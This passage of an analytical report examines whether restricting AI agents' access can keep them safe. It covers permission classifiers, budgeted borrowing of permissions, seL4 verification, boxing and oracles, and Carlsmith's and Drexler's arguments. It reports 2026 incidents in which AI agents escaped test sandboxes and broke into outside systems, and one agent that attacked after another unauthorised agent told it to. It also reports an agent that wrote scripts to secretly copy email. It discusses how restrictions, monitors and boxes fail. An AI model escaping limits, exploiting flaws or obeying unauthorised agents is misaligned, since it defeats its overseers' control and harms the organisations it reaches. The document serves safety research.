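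Noyan's trial included rules of this sort. One stopped any agent that could read uploaded files from also making web requests. While the classifier was working, the rules had no effect, because it never granted a forbidden combination. Noyan then switched the classifier off, to simulate an attacker getting past it, and applied the rules to everything a department was allowed. In three departments, they removed between 11.5 and 13.6 percent of the weighted permissions, but also blocked legitimate tasks: 6 percent in Engineering, 22 percent in Security and 31 percent in Data and Analytics. Nothing changed in the other three departments.

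Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 were harmless because they didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. The agent had lost one permission because its department held the other. A better rule would block one permission only after the agent has used the other, as Strands Box can. Noyan recommends this but didn't test it.

Such a rule has to take into account everything the agent has read, including files it can no longer access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that once private text is in an agent's working memory, revoking the agent's permission to read the file doesn't remove the text. Their design therefore blocks the agent from writing publicly for the rest of a session once it has read both private data and untrusted content. A programmer with a legitimate reason to move private code into a public project would need an exception from the owner or a trusted way of cleaning the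 code first. Starting a new session wouldn't help, because the agent would have to read the same material again.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the field's two main unsolved problems are how to limit combined access and how to enforce permissions at the moment an agent uses a tool.

### Lending access for a few minutes

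Most of these methods decide whether an agent gets a permission, but how long it keeps the permission matters too. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent hold very few permissions by default and borrow others for minutes at a time, paying from a budget that slowly refills. The cost per minute is

cost = *s* × (total power of the borrowed permissions), where *s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

In their example, permission to read has a power of 1 and permission to write has a power of 3. The fraction *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session has acquired. An agent that has read public issues has been exposed to untrusted content, so *φ* is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5. Borrowing permission to read the project's code then costs 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public project adds an outside channel, which raises *φ* to 2/3 and *s* to 3, so reading and writing together cost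 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent also asked for private data, *φ* would reach 1 and the cost would be infinite, so the system refuses the request whatever the budget. The full design also charges more for repeated requests.

In a simulated repair job, an agent that first got temporary permission to read, then added permission to write for six minutes, used 93 units of its budget. Getting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a simulated attack, a prompt injection made an agent request access to one private project after another. The system blocked it from publishing anything, and its budget ran out after it had had access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each.

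Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers in these illustrations, so the results don't show how the method would perform in practice. Choosing a budget also brings back the original problem, since a smaller budget prevents more misuse but also stops more honest work. The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, which is a poor guide to the harm the agent can do, because copying a password takes less than a second. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would either forbid anything whose misuse can't be undone or require approval each time.

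### How much refused work is acceptable?

No setting is right for every company, because the best one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a classifier thinks a task needs a certain permission with probability *p*. Let *E* be the cost of granting a permission the task doesn't need, and *R* the cost of refusing one it does. Granting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, and refusing has an expected cost of *pR*. The company should therefore grant the permission when

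*p* > *E* / (*E* + *R*)

Noyan's recommended setting requires a confidence of 0.8 for the riskiest permissions and 0.4 for the least risky. If the classifier's confidence is accurate, the first threshold treats an unneeded permission as four times as bad as a wrongly refused one, and the second treats it as two-thirds as bad. These ratios may suit some companies, but the trial doesn't show how much harm either mistake does.

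The sufficiency claim makes *E* especially hard to estimate. If the agent's motives might be as bad as possible, *E* has to reflect the worst thing the agent could do with the permission. The payment company can estimate this because its cap limits the loss to €35,000 between checks. For permission to read a customer database, the worst case depends on what the database contains and who might obtain the data. A cautious company would have to set *E* so high that the agent would rarely get access.

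Current tests help little with these estimates. They count a blocked newsletter and a blocked emergency repair as equal failures. They mostly use short tasks, with a limit of five steps in the tool-choice scenarios, so they show little about long projects where some needs become clear only partway through. Noyan's tasks come with a list of the permissions they need, but nobody has such a list for new real-world work. When the tests include an adversary, it is an outsider who plants text for the agent to read. None tests an agent that deliberately phrases its requests or plans its work to collect permissions it doesn't need.

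The tests also end at the refusal. If a programmer gives her agent a credential for all of her projects because it keeps stalling, a test would record only the earlier safe refusals.

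## Do the restrictions hold as systems become more capable?

None of the agents in those tests was trying to get past its limits. The third condition for the sufficiency claim is that enforcement would hold even against an agent that was trying to. In 2026, agents from several AI companies reached systems they had no permission to use. These incidents alone don't settle whether restrictions hold as agents become more capable, because restrictions fail for different reasons, and not all of those reasons become more serious as capability increases.

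### Three ways a restriction can fail

Suppose the payment company wants to keep the drafter off the internet. If a technician leaves a connection open by mistake, that is a configuration error, because every program follows its settings but the settings are wrong. If the settings are right but a bug in the firewall lets some traffic through, that is a flaw in the trusted base. If the settings and the firewall are both in order, the drafter might still reach the outside world through an employee who forwards its notes. Every check then works properly, but someone outside the system is lending the drafter access.

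An AI system can get around a restriction when a person or program with more access acts on its behalf, which is easy to overlook because nothing has broken. The finance director used her access this way when she prepaid €200,000 because of a false note. Programs do the same when they act on files an agent has written. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that his researchers presented seven cases in which coding agents escaped their sandboxes through interactions with trusted software outside. His company has a commercial interest in the problem, but OpenAI gives the same warning about its own sandbox.

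People make configuration errors, and probably make more of them as their systems grow more complicated. A more capable agent doesn't cause more of these errors, but it is more likely to notice an open connection and know how to use it. Once agents find nearly every such error, further capability adds little to the risk, which then depends mainly on how often people make mistakes.

The danger from a flaw in the trusted base depends much more on the model's ability. A bug that no agent can find does no harm, and it may sit in a program for years. It becomes a way out as soon as someone runs a model that can find it, even if the program hasn't changed. The fact that a sandbox held last year's model is therefore weak evidence that it will hold this year's.

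Suppose the trusted base has *n* flaws, any of which would let the agent out, and the agent finds each with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

probability that the restrictions hold = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If an AI agent has a 1 percent chance of finding each of 20 flaws in its restrictions, it finds none of them, and the restrictions hold, 82 percent of the time. If a more capable agent has a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw, the restrictions hold only 12 percent of the time. Engineers would have to remove 18 of the 20 flaws to get back to about 81 percent. Real flaws aren't independent and nobody knows how many there are, but the example shows why modest repairs may not keep up with a large gain in ability.

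People may also lend a system more access as it becomes more capable. Stix and colleagues expect more advanced systems to be better at persuading people to grant them access. A better agent is also right more often, so even if it never tries to persuade anyone, people have less reason to check its work and more reason to connect other programs to it.

### How good are models at breaking into systems?

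The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, gives results for a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the part that held a fictional company's research. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

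| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

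The test was easier than a real attack might be, because no human or AI defenders were watching the network, some of Windows' protections were off, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security. The error occurred even though AISI had built the network with a specialist security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its design.

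The models were also breaking into a company's network, while an agent in a sandbox has to break out of something much smaller, so the result is only indirect evidence about sandboxes. A model that fails this test may still escape a sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the test, but it took part in the July breakout at OpenAI.

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also expected models with similar abilities to become available for anyone to download during 2027. Whoever runs such a model can remove its developer's safeguards, so the limits around it would matter even more.

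### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face after leaving a test environment that should have kept them off the open internet. They were able to do this because software in the trusted base had flaws that nobody knew about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company then paused some training, isolated its test machines more strictly, and required automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in training and tests that involve tools.

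Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests that were meant to be offline but had internet access because of a configuration error. Anthropic stopped its security tests and began tightening its monitoring and checks on outside testers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

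Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini entered the companies' systems in May, also from a test that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, and that Google and its testing partner then changed their procedures. Meta disclosed a similar case. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack, and the testing partner said it had fixed all known problems.

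In all three cases, that partner was an Israeli startup called Irregular. OpenAI also had a case in Irregular's tests. The four companies' disclosures are therefore largely evidence of one fault in one firm's test environment, not of four independent failures. They also show that a single configuration error can affect several companies when they rely on the same supplier.

AISI also had an incident, after deliberately giving agents internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would. They were meant to attack only a simulated network, but some acted against real people and services. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another company. The agents had more access than the task required, and nothing enforced the limit AISI intended, so the incident does not show enforcement failing. AISI paused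 its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In the autumn, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case at Anthropic, and *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

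Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm in late June, but the tests went on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, OpenAI took the affected service offline in early July, revoked credentials, repaired the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet.

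The failures at Anthropic were hard to spot because they were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. Someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

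### What do security tests reveal about ordinary use?

Nearly all of these incidents happened during security tests in which testers told the models to break into something. In many of these tests, the testers had also left off the safeguards used on released models, to measure what a model can do. The rate of break-ins in these tests is therefore not a valid estimate of the rate for an agent doing routine work, such as sorting invoices.

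The missing safeguards seem to matter a great deal. OpenAI repeated the kind of test that led to the incident, this time using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, and the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. Both companies made these judgments themselves, after the event, when they already knew what behaviour to look for.

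But most of these safeguards don't restrict access, so restricting access is supposed to be enough without them. A test with the model's usual restraints removed is a fair way to check that claim, though not a fair forecast of ordinary use. In OpenAI's case, enforcement failed even though engineers had tested and validated it.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the trouble back to an ordinary spreadsheet task in training, rather than a security test. The agent couldn't complete the task because it had no access to the files it needed. Later, 93 percent of the security tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. A restriction that prevents a persistent agent from finishing its work can therefore give it a reason to test the restriction. The designers of the payment company's cap would have to consider how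 the agents, as well as the manager, will respond when it blocks an urgent bill.

Once the limits had failed, the models' own conduct affected how much harm followed. Anthropic found that its oldest model continued after identifying its target as real, while its newest stopped. A third model correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few incidents, which were not a controlled comparison. Still, they suggest that a model's motives matter even when its access is restricted, because restrictions sometimes fail and there is then little else to prevent harm.

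OpenAI's agents also influenced one another. One agent hesitated over whether an attack was authorised, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, told it to. An agent with good intentions can therefore use its access on behalf of one with worse intentions if it can't tell who is entitled to give it orders.

The limits may be weaker in ordinary use than in a laboratory. A developer's laptop may hold years of forgotten passwords, and its sandbox may not have started. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh noted that AISI's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. However, Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that all major US banks use agents and that no such incident had affected any of them by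 November. Several banks nevertheless cut their agents' access and moved passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach.

Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes another OpenAI case, which doesn't fit the pattern of the July incident. An agent wrote scripts meant to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training intended to help models resist prompt injection. If so, this is another example of safety training backfiring, as in the account-deletion experiment that Li and Zhao describe. A firm limit on where email can go would still have helped if the scripts had run.

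### What can a proof guarantee?

Repairing flaws one at a time leaves an unknown number behind. Formal verification is an attempt to show that there are none, by proving mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. Its proof has several links:

1. A specification states how the kernel should respond to every request.
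2. A proof shows that the kernel's source code, written in the language C, does only what the specification allows.
3. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code.
4. In some versions of the kernel, another proof shows that the specification itself protects programs from one another. One program can't change another's data, take its resources or read its information without permission.

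For changes to data, the links combine as follows:

what the machine code does ⊆ what the C code allows ⊆ what the specification allows ⊆ behaviour without unauthorised changes

A proof in which a computer has checked every step is the strongest support available for the third condition, because a more capable agent can't find an exception to a correct proof. If the trusted base consisted only of verified code and the proof's assumptions held, *q* would be zero no matter how capable the agent was.

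Developers of the seL4 kernel report that nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009. They have found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it, including the code that starts the kernel. They have also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as those that use several processor cores or Intel's support for virtual machines. Both features are common on the machines that run AI agents.

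The developers list the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. These matter most here:

| Assumption | Consequence for a machine that runs agents |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | People have reviewed this code, but the current proof doesn't cover it |
| The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it | A faulty processor could break the separation between programs |
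| No device with direct access to memory misbehaves | The software that controls such devices needs its own proof |
| Secrets can leak only through channels that the proof's model includes | Programs may still be able to signal to each other through timing, as Lampson described |

The proof also holds only if people set the kernel up correctly. For some versions, seL4's developers supply a verified program that reads a written description of who may access what and configures the machine to match. The program prevents mistakes in carrying out the description but not in writing it. If the company's description mistakenly lets the drafter release payments, the kernel will let it do so.

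The seL4 proof doesn't cover most of an agent deployment. The coding sandboxes on ordinary laptops rely on Windows, macOS or Linux, whose kernels are far larger than seL4 and have no comparable proof. On seL4, the company would still need the agent's runtime, the network proxy, the credential broker and the payment service. OpenAI traced the agents' escape to flaws in a supporting service the agents were allowed to use, so a verified kernel under their sandbox wouldn't have prevented it. A kernel proof also doesn't cover the people and programs that act on an agent's work.

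A small company has a better chance of proving something useful about the program that enforces its spending cap, because that program is short. Suppose an engineer proves that it never releases more than €5,000 on any calendar day, and the company concludes that it can lose at most €35,000 between weekly checks. If an employee checks the bank statement at noon every Monday, the agents could release €5,000 that afternoon, €30,000 from Tuesday to Sunday, and another €5,000 the following Monday morning. The company would lose €40,000 even though the program obeyed its specification. That is still below the €50,000 that the company counts as serious, but only because it had left some room for error.

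### The same skills in defence

Defenders can use capable models too. OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped the intrusion, then used open-source models to contain the damage and reconstruct events. While reviewing the incident, OpenAI's models found further flaws in the software that had failed, which OpenAI reported to the software's supplier. OpenAI also plans to have models continuously test the isolation of its machines. These are a few examples from the companies involved, and AISI's test had no defenders, so this evidence doesn't show whether capable models help attackers or defenders more.

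Defenders have some advantages over an agent in a sandbox. They can read the source code, search for flaws before the agent starts, and redesign any part of the sandbox. Each flaw they repair lowers *n* for every later agent. If the defenders' model is at least as good as the restricted one and has more time, it should find most of the flaws the agent could find.

The hardest case is the first run of a new model that is more capable than all the others. Its developer can check the sandbox only with weaker models or with the new model itself. Engineers can use the new model's help without trusting it, because they can confirm each flaw it reports. But they can't confirm that it has reported every flaw, and under the sufficiency claim they can't assume that it would.

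Once a flaw is found, it also has to be repaired. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but Business Standard reports that banks already have trouble keeping up with the flaws that AI tools uncover. An agent could exploit a known flaw before the company repairs it, and a hurried repair can introduce a new flaw. If a quick repair is impossible, the company may have to switch the agent off or cut its access until the repair is ready, again losing the useful work it would have done.

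The AI companies have worked on alignment as well as stronger restrictions. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It now trains models to stop safely when a task is impossible and evaluates a new model's alignment before using it internally, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

Better bug-finding tools do little about lent access, because there may be no bug to find. To guard against another false note from the drafter, the company could require a second employee to phone the supplier before any prepayment. That rule would restrict the director's access to money rather than the drafter's.

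## How does access restriction relate to the wider problem of controlling intelligent machines?

Even if the payment company repairs every flaw, so that its agents can't do anything their permissions forbid, an agent might still cause serious harm using the permissions it has. That would violate the first condition for the sufficiency claim, that every serious harm needs a resource people can withhold. Harm could also come from an agent that nobody has restricted, which would violate the fifth condition, that people make good decisions about every system that matters. People were arguing about both problems decades before capable agents existed.

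### What a system can do and what it wants

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares a developer who wants a machine to carry out her wishes with an employer who wants the same from an employee. An employer can watch how an employee behaves before trusting him with more. Bostrom thinks this won't work for a very intelligent machine, because one with bad aims could behave well until it no longer needed to. He divides the other methods into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. The table follows *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter, and adds how each method relates to access restriction:

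| Method | What people do | Relation to access restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Keep the system's contact with the outside world to a minimum | An extreme form of it |
| Stunting | Limit the system's abilities or its information | Withholding information restricts access, but weakening the model doesn't |
| Incentives | Arrange things so that cooperation serves the system's own aims | Depends on it, because the system must be unable to seize the reward |
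| Tripwires | Test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a line | The shutdown withdraws all access, but only after a test has caught something |
| Motivation selection | Give the system aims that make it safe | None, since this is alignment |

Access restriction therefore covers boxing and part of stunting. Bostrom sees difficulties with both. A boxed system has to interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. Withholding information may also achieve less than it seems, because an intelligent system can infer a lot from limited information. An invoice reader that sees only supplier mail might work out the company's planned launches for next year from its orders for parts.

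The science writer Brian Clegg, whom the reading group quotes, thinks Bostrom gives too little thought to cutting off the electricity, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This is a reasonable point, since people can withhold electricity. But they have to notice the trouble in time and be able to manage without the system. The payment company could pay its suppliers by hand for a week. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the example of an army that might be overrun if it froze its AI in the middle of a war.

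### Confining a system to answering questions

The strictest box that still allows useful work lets a system only receive questions from people and return answers. Researchers call a system confined this way an oracle. It has no tools, money or internet access, and its row in the access matrix contains little more than permission to write a reply.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called such confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have almost two years to think for every minute the masters spent reading a message. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could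 eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

Besides speed, this argument requires that the prisoner wants to leave and knows enough about his masters to mislead them, and that they follow his advice. The masters also control how long he thinks, since they can limit his computing time. They could stop the machine after each answer and erase its memory, which would make a plan lasting centuries much harder to carry out. But a machine that gets a few seconds per question and remembers nothing would be a poor adviser on a long project. Vinge was also describing only a human-like mind that runs very fast. He thought a mind that was better as well as faster would differ profoundly from ours, though he couldn't say exactly how.

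In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more favourable to oracles as a stopgap. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he says that if people knew superintelligence was only ten years away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers, rather than a general-purpose agent. But he points out that an oracle would have reasons to escape. More computing power would help it answer correctly, and control over the questions would let it choose easy ones. The goal of giving correct answers could therefore lead a system to try to escape, even if it had no ill will towards people.

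Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, looks for the long-term solution in machines' objectives. He criticises the usual practice of designing a system to pursue a fixed objective, because people can't specify such objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that are uncertain what the true objective is. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since their decision is evidence that it has misunderstood what they want. If the design works, the machine would accept its limits, which people can't count on under the sufficiency claim.

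### When a permitted answer does the harm

An oracle affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers, but those people have bank accounts, passwords and laboratories. An answer could persuade them to release the system, mislead them into a disastrous decision, or give accurate help to someone who wants to make a weapon. The enforcement point would allow all of these answers, because each is a permitted reply to a permitted question.

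In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the danger of persuasion by playing a confined AI in text conversations with two people who were sure they would never let one out. Both let him out. He later played three more games and won one. The games are weak evidence about real guards because he never published the conversations, the players were volunteers, and giving in would have had no terrible consequences. They do show that some people who feel certain they would resist are wrong, even when the persuader is only human.

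One defence is to shorten the system's answers. A system that must choose from a list of *n* options can send at most log₂ *n* bits of information per answer. If a drug company asks which of 1,024 compounds to test next, the reply carries ten bits, which isn't enough for a persuasive speech or a hidden program. But length is a poor measure of danger. The answer to "Is this bridge safe to open?" carries one bit, and a false "yes" could kill hundreds of people.

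It matters more whether people could accept the worst answer on the list. If all 1,024 compounds are safe to handle, the worst choice wastes some laboratory time. The drug company is then protected in the same way as the payment company is by its daily cap. Even a malicious oracle can meet the first condition for such questions.

Another defence is to check each answer before using it. A short program can check a mathematical proof that took a great intelligence to find, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Checking doesn't work for most advice about medicine, war or the economy, because the only complete test is to follow the advice and see what happens.

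Bostrom suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch many individual errors. It would work less well against oracles that were all trying to deceive people, because each might predict which lie the others would tell.

A more ingenious design tries to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. Suppose the payment company wants a forecast of next month's steel price:

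1. The oracle writes down its forecast.
2. A random device decides whether to hide it, perhaps one time in a hundred.
3. If the device hides the forecast, nobody reads it. At the end of the month, a program compares it with the actual price and gives the oracle a score.
4. If the device doesn't hide it, the company uses the forecast, and the oracle gets no score.

The oracle can earn a score only for an answer that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by writing something to influence a reader. But this design depends on the oracle's motives, because it helps only if the oracle cares about nothing except the score. An oracle that wanted to escape could ignore the score and write whatever would persuade the company. The design also works only for questions whose answers will become known even if nobody reads the oracle's reply. The oracle could be scored on a price prediction, but not on a plan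 that someone has to carry out before anyone knows whether it works.

The first condition therefore holds for an oracle only in a fairly weak sense. People can always withhold their help by refusing to act on its answers. They don't need to refuse when the answer is a proof or a list of harmless compounds. But when the answer is open-ended advice on an important question, which is much of what people would want from a superhuman adviser, they must either trust it or give up its benefit.

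### Can people foresee every harmful option?

Carlsmith considers all of a system's options, not only its answers. His argument runs as follows:

1. A system that sets out to do harm needs both a motive and an option that would work. If it has no such option, it is safe whatever its motives.
2. A very capable system may find strategies that people could not have thought of, or would not recognise as harmful while the system was carrying them out. People therefore can't be sure they have removed every harmful option.
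3. Developers can limit the abilities of weaker systems, but this can't fully solve the problem for a superintelligence, which by definition is far better than people at every intellectual task.
4. A well-designed environment could in principle still block even superhuman strategies. But working out what to block would probably take superhuman help, and that help has to be safe too.
5. Restricting options is therefore most promising for earlier, weaker systems.

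Part of the difficulty is that a defender can lose to someone no cleverer than himself. Carlsmith illustrates this with two equally skilled robbers, one of whom has to protect a painting in a museum from the other. The guard could have thought of any one of the ways to steal it, but there may be far too many to prevent in advance.

A museum doesn't have to list every possible theft if it can put the painting in a vault with one door. Similarly, a payment company's daily cap limits losses even from thefts that nobody has imagined. Restricting access this way weakens the second step of Carlsmith's argument when the harm depends on a single well-guarded resource. It does little against harms with many possible routes, such as misleading a government or causing an epidemic. It also works only if there is no other way to reach the resource, and a superhuman system might find one using physics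 or psychology that its designers didn't know.

Developers can look for overlooked escape routes by having a team attack the system's environment. If they suspect that an escape would take five steps, they can let the team attempt each step separately, so that no single success lets anything out. The team has to be about as capable as the system it represents, and even then, its failure doesn't prove that the system would fail too. Carlsmith compares two equally clever prisoners, one of whom fails to escape while the other thinks of something new. Tests in a replica add another uncertainty, because the designers may have left out a feature that a superintelligence would exploit.

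Carlsmith would prefer to get the safe superhuman help for the fourth step from people working with weaker AI systems that they have reason to trust. Together they would help secure the next generation of systems, and so on. The alternative, which Carlsmith calls "extremely dicey", is to use an untrusted superintelligence to help restrict itself or another one. It might deliberately leave a gap that only a superhuman checker could be relied on to notice.

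He therefore hopes for a period in which restricted AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity but can still greatly speed up safety research. During that time, people could rely heavily on restrictions and use the research to learn how to shape the motives of later systems. He wants them to succeed at this well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The period may be shorter than a comparison of general intelligence suggests, because a system's abilities can be very uneven. To escape, an agent only needs to be better than people at something its limits depend on. Carlsmith notes that even a system short of superintelligence might devise strategies people can't recognise. The models' success in the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test suggests that computer security is one field where this could happen early.

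### Systems that nobody has restricted

Even an oracle that never misled anyone would not make other people's systems safe. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a careful developer who builds a completely harmless AI. A careless developer admires it and builds his own without the same precautions, and everyone dies. To prevent this, people would have to learn how to build a safe system and also stop every dangerous one, anywhere, forever.

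Neither restricting nor aligning one developer's AI makes another developer's AI safe. But people could give a trustworthy AI broad access and ask it to defend them against other systems. dynomight points out that a defender confined to a box, or able only to answer questions, would probably lose to an attacker with neither limit. The restrictions that protect people from the defender also make it less useful against other threats. Still, giving an AI control of weapons and the power to stop all its rivals would be frightening even if its motives seemed good.

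Competition makes unrestricted systems more likely. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, so people would favour the more dangerous kind. He thought laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. That seems hasty, because a restriction may hinder a system so little that few competitors would bother to remove it. Keeping a credential outside a sandbox, for example, barely slows an agent down. Vinge's argument is stronger for restrictions that block a large share of useful work.

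People can also restrict access to a resource instead of restricting particular systems. For example, a company that synthesises DNA can screen every customer's orders for dangerous sequences, including orders from a customer acting for an AI that nobody controls. Likewise, refusal by default in the access matrix covers systems that have no row. Restrictions can therefore limit unfamiliar systems, provided the resource's owner applies them and the systems can't break in.

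Access restriction works only if every owner refuses dangerous requests. Suppose twelve companies could make a dangerous genetic sequence, and each independently catches 95 percent of orders for it. The chance that all twelve catch it is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent, so someone who tried every company would succeed about 46 percent of the time. If someone can cause harm using only software that is already free to copy, there may be no owner who can refuse access.

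Society could also limit how much damage any one system can do. dynomight compares this with spreading out a population to protect it from nuclear attack. One large American warhead would cause heavy damage within about three kilometres. Roughly 1,200 people would live in that area at the average population density of the continental United States, and about 670 times as many at Manhattan's density. Spreading out would therefore greatly reduce the number of people one warhead could harm. But a hostile superintelligence, unlike a bomb, could adapt to such defences. If people divided into isolated groups to slow a pandemic, it might design a virus that birds could carry between them.

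Carlsmith recommends similar measures, including better cybersecurity, better defences against disease, and more cooperation between countries. These measures don't require anyone to find every dangerous system first. But he expects that protecting the world against a superintelligence would take superhuman help, just as protecting a single laboratory would.

Restricting one's own systems may still gain time. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to slowing down research, since they help while people look for a better solution but don't stop a rival from overtaking the restricted system. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restricted system might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might help people reach a more stable situation before a rival appears.

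### Many bounded services

Drexler's later *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed getting most of the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services rather than a single superhuman agent. Each service would take on a limited task, use limited time and resources, deliver a result and stop. To develop a vaccine, one service might propose candidates, a second predict their side effects and a third design the trials, while people choose at each stage. Other services would work on improving these services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, but none would need a long-term goal of its own.

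Drexler's proposal resembles least privilege applied across a whole economy, and it offers ways to address both gaps. Several independently built services can check one another's results, so one misleading answer does less harm. Drexler also argued that an unaligned superintelligent agent need not threaten the stability of the world, because by the time someone built one, other people would already have highly capable services for finding software flaws, detecting attacks and planning defences. The agent would have to compete with those services rather than with unaided humans.

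The payment company example shows one weakness of the proposal, since a single false invoice can pass through all three of the company's narrow agents. Dividing the work helps only if someone also examines what the parts can do together, and the services can't check one another independently if the same model runs most of them.

The market hasn't closely followed Drexler's plan for bounded services. Many customers want an assistant that accepts a vague request and works out the steps. Someone can also turn a set of services into an agent by connecting them to a model that calls them in a loop. People could therefore choose bounded services for their most dangerous work, but having that option won't stop others from building general agents.

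### How restriction and alignment affect each other

In Carlsmith's framework, a system misbehaves when its best harmful option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Let *p* be the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds. Let *S*, *F* and *C* be the values that the system itself places on success, on failure and on cooperating. If it simply weighs these against each other, it will make the attempt when

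*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Access restriction lowers *p*, the system's chance of success, while alignment lowers *S*, the value it places on success, or raises *C*, the value it places on cooperation. Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, failure 0 and cooperation 20. It will make the attempt if its chance of success is above 20 percent. Imperfect restrictions that cut this chance from 50 to 10 percent would deter it. Training that raised the value of cooperation to 60 would also deter it, without any new restrictions. To this extent, restriction and alignment can substitute for each other.

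The substitution fails when cooperation is worth no more to the system than failure, which is the case that matters most for the sufficiency claim. The threshold is then zero, so the system will take any chance it gets, and only perfect restrictions could prevent harm. If its motives are even moderately good, the restrictions can be much weaker. The formula also assumes that the system calculates its interests consistently, which current agents may not do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents began looking for ways round their limits after a restriction made an ordinary task impossible, and they didn't need a long-term plan to do so.

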